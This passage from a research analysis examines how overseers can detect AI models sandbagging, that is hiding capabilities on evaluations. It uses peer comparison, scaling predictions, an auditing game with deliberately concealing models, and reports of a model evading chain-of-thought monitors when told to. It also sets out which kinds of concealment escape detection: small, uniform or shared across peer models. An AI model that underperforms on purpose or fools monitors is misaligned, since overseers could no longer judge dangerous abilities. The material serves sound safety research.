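Kearns used 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks. He withheld one task at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80 percent of scores on that task, and predicted the top 20 percent. The table gives the average squared error on a converted scale, where lower is better.

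| Basis of prediction | Lowest 80% of scores | Top 20% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

The advantage of structured capabilities over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70 percent of it in the right-hand column. Model size alone did far worse than either, and it is a cruder measure than compute because it ignores how much text a model learned from. All three methods were less accurate on the highest scores, which matter most to a safety overseer.

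### Why equal compute gives unequal ability

One reason is that training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to reach, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> a year later.

A model trained with the same compute one year later has about 0.3 more units of ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that would raise a score from 50 to 57 percent. The estimate is very uncertain because three generations of Meta's Llama models gave such different results that the yearly saving in compute could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold. The later model's expected score could then be anywhere from about 52 to 62 percent.

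Post-training, the further training done after the main run, can also add a great deal of ability with little compute. In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index. Less than a month later it released R1, which scores 139.7. DeepSeek had made R1 by training V3's base model to reason at length before answering.

Part of that gain comes from models writing out long chains of reasoning, which uses more compute for each answer. Figures for training compute don't include this extra compute. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest index score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models without this ability. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made just before reasoning models appeared would have been slightly too low for the following year.

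Distillation also makes compute a less reliable guide to ability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model benefits from compute that its own training run did not use. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

If an overseer estimates a new model's expected score from older models, the estimate will usually be too low, because better methods, post-training, longer thinking and distillation all make the new model more capable than its training compute suggests. The model can then hide some ability without scoring below the estimate. Comparing it only with recent models trained in similar ways would reduce the problem, but developers would have to disclose how they trained their models, including any use of distillation.

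### The strongest model has no equal peer

Most models have others close to them in ability. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI's index had four models within 1.5 points of one another: Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Each score had a 90 percent interval of roughly 3 points on either side, so their order was uncertain.

BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model without a close neighbor in the table, and a model that clearly surpasses all others has no close neighbor. The S-curve method has a related weakness on the newest and hardest benchmarks, where few models have scored well. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would make expected scores too low. The overseer has to extend a trend beyond the existing data, and a new model may depart from that trend.

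Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis of Anthropic's results, estimates from a graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, two months would have added fewer than 3 points, so an overseer extending the trend would have expected about 156. Mythos Preview could therefore have hidden about 5 points of ability and still met that expectation.

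Even afterwards, it was unclear how much the trend had changed. Anthropic calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method for detecting such changes usually caught a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no change.

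The jump might not have been predictable from compute either. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details private. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training had used about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute. If he is right, an overseer who knew the figure would have had little reason to expect an unusual model.

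Epoch AI estimates that in cybersecurity, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had at first seemed closely matched, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, so large differences in ability barely showed. The gap became clear when testers used the final version and harder benchmarks.

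Later in April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro exceeded the trend in general ability by a smaller margin. It scores 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, while a line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the data, reaches about 159 by GPT-5.5 Pro's release. The difference equals about two months of progress, but it could be measurement error, since the trend value falls just inside the 90 percent interval for the model's score.

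Claude Fable 5, released less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro, has about the same score. An overseer can recalculate a model's expected score when an equally strong rival appears, but the developer may already have released the model by then.

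## Does a score below expectation reveal concealment?

An overseer that has an expected score must still decide how large a shortfall deserves attention. Honest models rarely score exactly as predicted, so some shortfall is normal. The simplest rule is to flag every model whose shortfall exceeds a set cutoff.

### The two errors of a shortfall test

The test can flag an honest model (a false positive) or pass one that is hiding ability (a miss). Suppose prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table shows how often the test would flag a model at two cutoffs.

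| Points the model hides | Flagged if the cutoff is 8.2 points | Flagged if the cutoff is 11.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 15% | 4% |
| 9.5 | 60% | 34% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% |

The lower cutoff wrongly flags one honest model in 20. The higher one wrongly flags one in 100 but misses two-thirds of the models that hide 9.5 points. Only better predictions can reduce both errors at once.

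The test usually misses small amounts of concealment at either cutoff, and a small amount may be enough to keep a model's score below the capability threshold. If the threshold is 70 and a model's true score is 72, hiding 3 points is enough. A model with a true score of 89 has to hide about 20, and the test will almost always flag it. The test therefore works best on models far above the threshold, which are also likely to be the most dangerous.

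### How often would a flag be right?

A test that catches 60 percent of concealing models and wrongly flags only 5 percent of honest ones sounds fairly reliable. But the share of flagged models that are really concealing also depends on how common concealment is to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate:

share of flags that are right = (*b* × *c*) ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*),

where *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of concealing models that the test catches, and *f* is the share of honest models that it wrongly flags.

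Suppose 1 model in 100 conceals capability, and 10,000 models are tested. The test flags 60 of the 100 concealing models and 5 percent of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 495. Only 60 of the 555 flagged models, or about 11 percent, are concealing capability.

| Share of models that conceal | Share of flagged models that conceal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% |
| 1 in 2 | 92% |

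Nobody knows the real base rate for commercial models, so nobody can say which row applies. At a base rate of 1 in 100, a flag is a good reason to investigate a model but a poor reason to accuse it or its developer. An overseer that investigated only flagged models would find one concealing model in about every nine investigations, compared with one in every 100 if it chose models at random.

Requiring models to fail a second test with the same error rates would raise the share of flagged models that are concealing capability from 11 to 59 percent, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Often they won't be, because a model that really is weak for its training compute will fall short on every test that uses compute to set the expected score. The second test should therefore be of a different kind, such as trying to train the model to show the missing ability.

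Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. If an overseer runs 20 independent tests on an honest model, each with a 5 percent chance of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 64 percent. The overseer therefore needs a stricter cutoff for each test, and will miss more concealment as a result.

### Innocent reasons for a low score

Refusals alone can produce a large shortfall. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63 percent on 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. An overseer who expected about 85 percent and saw only the raw score would find a shortfall of 22 points, none of it caused by hidden underperformance.

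Low effort is harder to interpret. In April 2026, researchers reported comparing four coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) on a task involving the game Connect Four, with eight trials per agent. GPT-5.4 stood out by using far less of its allotted time than the other three. In a 16-trial follow-up with prompts that looked less like a test, it used more of its time.

They called this result consistent with sandbagging but not diagnostic of it. An agent that holds back when it recognizes a test should work longer when the task looks ordinary, as GPT-5.4 did. But new wording can change an agent's behavior for other reasons. A test-like prompt might lead it to stop as soon as it meets the stated requirements, while a looser one might lead it to keep improving its program. Working time also measures effort rather than ability, and an agent that finishes early may have done the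 job well.

Comparison with peers was still useful in this study. The ranking alone proved little, because one of any four agents has to use the least time. But the size of the gap gave the researchers a reason to run a more specific experiment, in which they compared GPT-5.4 with itself under different prompts.

### An auditing game with five models

Nobody could check whether GPT-5.4 was holding back, but in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, published in December 2025, the organizers knew which models were. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid ability, and a blue team tried to identify those two. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

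The game had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To be right about a concealing model, it had to put the chance of concealment at 90 percent or more. For an honest model, it had to say 50 percent or less. Taylor and colleagues report these estimates:

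| Model | Truth | Estimated chance of concealment, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hides ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hides ability on a hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Its estimates may exaggerate its confidence, since the rules gave it a reason to go above 90 percent, but it was still wrong about some models.

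Cedar's scores and mistakes looked like those of an honest, weaker model. The blue team's one warning came from a detector that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but the team did not trust it enough to rely on it.

The false positives show that a wrong expectation can make an honest model seem to be concealing capability. Yew was a copy of the weak reference model with inactive layers added to make it appear larger. The blue team expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious. An expected score based on model size would have led to the same mistake. On tic-tac-toe, the small reference model scored 97 percent, better than some much larger models, which made honest large models seem to be underperforming. An automated tool flagged Baobab's 49.9 percent accuracy on a science test as a possible sign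 of deliberate calibration.

However, the game did not test yardstick competition, because its rules forbade the blue team to compare the five models' scores with one another. This restriction was meant to imitate the testing of a single unknown model. The rules also forbade the team to work out which public models the five came from, because comparing a model with its original could have given the answer away. A real overseer might be able to demand that information, though a dishonest developer could lie about it. Cedar came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and an overseer who knew this could have compared it with honest models of that size instead of one with 8 billion.

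### Why training worked better than comparison

The blue team's best method was training on a single correct solution, as described earlier. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team changed its estimate from 25 to 96 percent. The team failed to detect Oak in this phase because it ran out of time to train the model on the hacking test. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

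The method probably works because a concealing model already has the ability, so training only has to change how the model responds to the test. One example can be enough for that, though it is far too little to teach a model chemistry.

Training on a correct solution can still raise an honest model's score. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning questions. A correct solution may show a model a better way to set out its work. On tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example. The gain can also overstate how much a model was hiding. Oak's score with the secret phrase that unlocked its ability showed that it was hiding only about 13 points on the hacking test, but training raised its score by almost three times as much.

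An evaluator that only wants an accurate score could train every model this way without learning which ones had been sandbagging. The AI Security Institute argues that detection is still worthwhile because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behavior.

The researchers list several reasons for caution about their results. The red team built the habit of underperforming directly into its models, so they did not have to reason about when to fail. A model that did might reveal its concealment. It might also resist training, for example by performing well whenever it recognized that it was being trained and underperforming again afterwards. In their summary of the game, Taylor and Bloom say that the concealing models may have been unrealistically hard to detect and unrealistically easy to restore to full performance. The models came from the same original model, and all the tests had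 clear right answers. With one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, the game can't provide reliable detection rates.

The practice round suggests that detection depends heavily on the quality of the concealment. The models in that round were simpler, and the blue team caught one of the two concealing models by reading its answers. The team flagged none of the three honest models.

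### Uniform and selective shortfalls

Cedar and Oak represent two kinds of concealment that show up differently in a table of scores. A selective shortfall lowers scores on one test or subject, while a uniform shortfall lowers scores on all of them. Suppose the top row shows a model's true scores.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Selective concealment | 80 | 75 | 50 |
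| Uniform concealment | 62 | 56 | 50 |

When the concealment is selective, the model's coding and mathematics scores still predict a score of about 70 in biology. If that prediction has a standard error of 5 points, the 20-point shortfall is four standard errors, which is large enough to stand out. When the concealment is uniform, the low coding and mathematics scores predict a low biology score too, so there is no shortfall.

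An estimate from training compute would still predict 70 for the uniformly weak model, but it is much less accurate. With a standard error of 15 points, a shortfall of 20 is only 1.3 standard errors, below both cutoffs in the first table. Comparison can therefore detect selective concealment fairly well, but uniform concealment only when it is large.

Selective concealment has been researchers' main concern since they began studying the subject. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) credits van der Weij and colleagues (2024) with first formally defining sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that prompts or training could make language models do badly on chosen capability tests without changing their general performance. They also proposed checking how a model's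 accuracy changes with question difficulty, since a model that fails on purpose may not make more mistakes on harder questions, as a model trying its best would.

The same idea is common in human testing. Suppose a model's ability is 1 on the scale described earlier, and a test has an easy question with a difficulty of −1 and a hard one with a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. The model should get the easy question right 88 percent of the time and the hard one 12 percent of the time. It has a 78 percent chance of passing the easy question and failing the hard one, and a 1.4 percent chance of the reverse. Many such reversals suggest that something other than ability is affecting the answers, even if the total score looks normal.

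Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They told models to be as cautious as possible during the test, to make them look safer than they usually were. In some runs the instruction applied to every question. In others it applied only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the cutoff to flag 10 percent of 171 ordinary models.

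| Where the model changed its behavior | Flagged for an unusual pattern of answers |
|---|---|
| One type of harm | 90% |
| Only when a phrase appeared | 97% |
| Every question | 35% |

A uniform change mostly went undetected because the model's answers looked like those of a different but ordinary model. The researchers detected 84 percent of these cases by giving the model a 40-question test and comparing the result with an earlier estimate of the same model's behavior. The two methods together detected 94 to 97 percent of cases of each kind.

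These rates come from models that followed an instruction on a test of refusals, so they may not apply to concealed capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also say they did not show their methods would catch a model trained to evade them. If only 1 model in 100 behaved selectively, a flag for an unusual pattern would be right just 8 or 9 percent of the time. That is slightly worse than in the example with a 60 percent catch rate, because this test wrongly flags twice as many honest models.

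A real selective shortfall may also be small. Oak hid about 13 points on a hacking test with 78 challenges. With one attempt at each challenge, luck could give the score a standard error of nearly 6 points. If the expected score had a standard error of 5 points, the combined error would be about 7.5, and the shortfall would be only 1.7 standard errors. Oak would probably be near the threshold for being flagged.

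Training can help detect uniform concealment, which comparison handles badly. After training on a single science problem, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking test and 41 on tic-tac-toe, because removing its concealment on one test removed much of it on others. Training on other tests did not raise Oak's hacking score. An overseer could therefore use comparison across subjects to look for selective concealment, and training on an ordinary subject to look for uniform concealment.

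Uniform concealment is also risky for the model. A model that scores badly on everything may look to its developer like a failed training run, and the developer may retrain or abandon it. If the model does well for customers but badly on every formal test, the difference is evidence of concealment. A model that hides only a dangerous ability avoids both problems, so selective concealment seems the more likely threat.

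### When monitors of reasoning miss it

Evaluators would depend less on scores if they could read a model's intentions. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can monitor this text for signs of deliberate failure. In the earlier experiment where a model had a reason to fail mathematics questions, its chain of thought revealed that it was underperforming.

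In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this evidence had become much less reliable. It instructed GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A monitor then read the models' reasoning on questions they had answered correctly without the instruction but got wrong with it.

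When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100 percent of these cases for GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11 percent for Astra. On a software engineering test, it caught none of Astra's cases. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, which checks a model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught almost none of the WMDP cases for either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

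Astra did this under instruction, so the result does not show that it sandbags without being told to. When OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning but did not tell it to evade the monitor, the monitor's catch rate on WMDP hardly changed.

The decline is partly because Astra can do more without writing anything down. The AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without any written reasoning, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question takes much less thought than solving such problems. Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the findings highlight the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

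A model that conceals capability by failing a test lowers its score, so scores are an obvious place to look. Astra's accuracy on WMDP fell by 16 points. If an overseer had predicted 85 percent from similar models and Astra's other results, with a standard error of 5 points, the shortfall would have been about three standard errors. The overseer could have noticed it without seeing any of Astra's reasoning.

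The comparison somewhat overstates how well the shortfall test works, since nothing in the experiment encouraged Astra to keep its score close to expectation. A model that hid 5 points instead of 16 would usually escape detection. A shortfall also can't show whether a model failed deliberately or lacked the ability, a limit OpenAI also notes for monitoring actions alone. The overseer needs other evidence to tell which.

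### Using the model as its own baseline

Models differ in many ways that have nothing to do with concealment, which weakens any comparison between them. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* describes a detector trained on internal signals from deceptive and honest text. It caught 89 percent of sandbagging when the comparison mixed different models, but 2 percent when each model was compared only with itself. The detector had learned to tell the models apart, even when both were honest.

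Several tests avoid this problem by changing something about the model or the question and comparing the results with the model's normal performance. One such test is to reword the same question. *Same Question, Different Lies* argues that a model without the knowledge will be consistently confused, while a model that is pretending has to choose how to look weak each time, and its choices may not match. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, this method caught 67 percent of sandbagging with a 5 percent false positive rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100, about 12 percent of flags would be correct, almost the same as in the worked example.

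Another test adds random noise to the model's weights. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting the tendency to underperform before it damages the underlying ability. Tice and colleagues divided the best score with noise by the score without it. This ratio ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. It never exceeded 1.14 for honest models, and some gain is expected by luck when the best of many noisy runs is picked.

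The method also worked on a model that nobody had told to underperform. Mistral Large was told to do its best on mathematics problems, but it read a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. Its score fell, and noise raised it again by about half.

Noise had much less effect on the auditing game's models. When Taylor and colleagues tested it after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was hiding ability and 1.04 where it was not. The ranges overlapped, so the researchers could not reliably separate concealment from ordinary room for improvement. Noise had roughly doubled the scores of models instructed to sandbag, which suggests that success against such models is weak evidence that the method works in harder cases.

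Below-chance scores would be stronger evidence, but they seem to be rare. *Below-Chance Blindness* told three small models to underperform in four subjects, with ten options per question. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject produced a score significantly below the 10 percent expected from guessing, and the lowest was 15.6 percent. When told to choose the least likely answer, two of the models scored far below chance, in one case 2.4 percent. These two models could avoid correct answers, but they did not do so when told only to underperform.

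The exact wording of an instruction to do worse can greatly change the pattern of a model's answers. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tested six versions of such an instruction on two small Llama models. A vague version lowered accuracy by about 8 points and left little trace in which letters the models chose. A version that told the model to identify the right answer and then avoid it led one model to choose the letter I on 99.9 percent of questions.

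An evaluator could easily spot that pattern without comparing the model with any other. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* warns that a model able to choose its wrong answers by their content would not favor particular letters, so this check may work worst on the most capable models.

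## What happens when models share training data or hide the same abilities?

Comparing a model with its peers works only if the peers show what they can do. If they hide the same ability, the expected score is too low, and the model's shortfall against it shrinks or disappears. This is correlated concealment, which can happen with or without coordination between the models.

### When the peers hide ability too

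Suppose that every model has a true score of *a*, that every model hides *h* points, and that the overseer uses the peers' average as the expected score. Then

shortfall = (*a* − *h*) − (*a* − *h*) = 0.

When the models all hide the same number of points, the shortfall is zero, no matter how many points they hide or how many peers are compared. For example, if the capability threshold is 70 and each model has a true score of 80 but hides 20 points, they all score 60 and pass because they are below the threshold.

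When only some of the peers conceal, part of the shortfall remains. In the table, each of the ten peers has a true score of 80, and those that conceal hide 20 points. The model under test also hides 20 points and scores 60.

| Peers that conceal | Mean of peers | Shortfall from mean | Median of peers | Shortfall from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78 | 18 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 in 10 | 72 | 12 | 80 | 20 |
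| 6 in 10 | 68 | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 in 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The median stays accurate when a minority of peers conceal but fails completely once most of them do. The mean loses accuracy gradually as more peers conceal. With six concealing peers, it still leaves a shortfall of 8 points, just under the earlier lower cutoff of 8.2. A wide gap between the mean and the median is itself a warning, because it suggests that the peers fall into two groups.

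An overseer could instead use the highest score among the peers, so that one honest peer would be enough to expose the rest. But the highest score is partly luck. If the scores of ten honest peers have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest will be about 8 points above their average, and an ordinary honest model will seem to fall short by that much.

More complex predictions have the same weakness. The S-curve method described earlier estimates a test's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it. If every model performs on a biology test as if its ability were 0.8 lower, the method fits the scores equally well by treating the test as 0.8 harder. A model that should score 73 percent then has a predicted score of 55 percent, which is the score it gets by hiding its ability.

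Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar confusion in real data from 72 language models answering 14,042 questions. When they fitted a difficulty curve to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed to make mistakes independently, because the curve treated the questions they all failed as hard. The shared mistakes became visible only as the researchers added other developers' models, which disagreed with OpenAI's on some of those questions, so the variety of the peer models can matter more than their number.

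### How many independent peers are there?

Peers can also mislead an overseer when none of them hides anything, because they may all do unusually well or badly on the same test. A simple model in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) splits each model's error into a part common to all the models and a part of its own. Let σ² be the variance of one peer's error and ρ the correlation between any two peers' errors. The common part has a variance of ρσ², which averaging does not reduce. The individual part has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ², which averaging over *n* peers divides by *n*. So

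variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*).

With ten peers and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ². An average of *m* independent peers would have a variance of σ² ÷ *m*, so these ten are worth 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 independent peers. In general,

effective number of peers = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent peers can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two peers' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand peers is less precise than the average of two independent ones. If each peer's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten peers at that correlation has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 if their errors were independent.

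Researchers have measured such correlations mainly to test whether panels of AI judges are reliable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. They used five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges, and compared these to three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known.

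| Source | Models compared | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models, seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges from five open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models, three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | Three models, three companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last effective number comes from applying the formula to Spiro's correlation. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction. Even so, Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

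In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did a larger survey of which wrong answers models choose, using two public leaderboards with 349 and 71 models. On the smaller one, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

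Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. In the simplest version of the measure, which counts only right and wrong, agreement on 91 percent would give a similarity of 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability that each model gives to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, which is a problem for an overseer, who most needs independent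 peers for the strongest models.

How much of this agreement is excessive depends on what the researcher treats as normal. When Jo and colleagues allowed some questions to be harder than others, most of the excess agreement in two leaderboard datasets disappeared. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, which can make shared mistakes look like hard questions. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty cut the correlation between models' errors from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explained little of the correlation. The two results are compatible if some questions are hard for language models in particular.

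All these studies measure shared errors, not shared concealment. No published study appears to have tested whether separately developed models hide the same abilities without being told to. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues built the concealment into their models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told several models to reach target scores, and the models that followed instructions better were also better at underperforming. This shows that several models can hide ability when told to, but not that they would hide the same one without being told to.

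The difference also matters for the formula, which describes errors that may go in either direction, whereas concealment always lowers scores. Averaging may do little to reduce an error that all models share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and averaging their answers typically left the bias about as large as before. Averaging would have shrunk independent biases almost fourfold.

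### How models become alike without coordinating

The most obvious cause is overlapping training data. Spiro suggests, without having tested it, that models from different companies make similar forecasts because they learned from much of the same public internet. Some of that text is about AI, including stories and research papers about systems that deceive their testers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such writing by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different collections of text. They then asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in scenarios that included sandbagging.

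In one experiment, models trained on ordinary web text chose the misbehaving action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate to 31 percent, adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent. Developers who train on the same web text could therefore give their models similar expectations about how an AI behaves in a test. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, because choosing a described action is different from failing a real test, and the reported rates combine sandbagging with other kinds of misbehavior. After further training, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary text.

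A second route is training on other models' outputs. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) notes that developers already train on text from strong competing models, and *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found signs of extensive distillation in most of the models it examined, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. If a teacher model deliberately gives poor answers about pathogens, its student learns from those answers and may be unable to do better. Comparing the two models could then miss the teacher's concealed ability, even though the student is hiding nothing.

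Traits can even pass between models through unrelated text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says that it loves cats.

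Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the prompt and disappeared when training adjusted the whole model instead of a small add-on. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it even when training adjusted the whole model. They also found that it can pass, much more weakly, between models with different starting values, training data and architectures. With one family of small models, 97 percent of runs showed a clear effect when teacher and student were copies of the same model, and the student's probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting values and read their training data in a different order, 19 percent of runs showed an effect, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

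Other comparisons also found little or no transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student of a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80 percent for a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

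Abilities can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student built on the same model gained 16.8 percentage points at counting letters after training on those answers. A student built on a different model scored 9.5 percent, close to its control's 9.3 percent. None of these experiments tested whether a habit of concealment can be passed on. If it behaves like the traits they did test, it would spread through unrelated text mainly among models with a common ancestor, so a developer's own earlier models would be risky peers for one another.

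Similar safety training might also suppress every model's performance on the same topics, such as weapons, even after testers have removed open refusals. The evidence is thin and mixed. Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose more steeply with accuracy in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models to make better judgments, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Neither study tested training on dangerous topics.

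Finally, evaluators often use the same software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that four models never chose the answer "unknown" in one set of tests, which looked like strong bias until the researchers found that their software had not shown the models the answer options. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes four unnoticed errors in public leaderboards that were large enough to change the rankings. Comparing models cancels out a fault that affects them all equally, but a fault that lowers only the peers' scores can hide a real shortfall in the model being tested.

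### When similarity helps

Similarity also makes a comparison more informative, since a model's score is hard to predict without a similar model to compare it with. Whether similar models help or hurt the search for concealed capability depends on how much they hide the same abilities.

Suppose a model hides 20 points, and the overseer can compare it with close peers, which predict its score with a standard error of 4 points, or with distant ones, which have a standard error of 6 and conceal nothing. If the close peers hide half as much as the model, they leave a shortfall of 10 points, or 2.5 standard errors. The distant peers leave the full 20 points, or 3.3 standard errors. Close peers are the better choice only if

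1 − shared part of the concealment > error with close peers ÷ error with distant peers.

Here the right side is 4 ÷ 6, so close peers are better if they share less than a third of the concealment. Choosing distant peers may reduce accuracy only slightly in practice. As noted earlier, leaving out all other models from the same developer did not clearly worsen score predictions.

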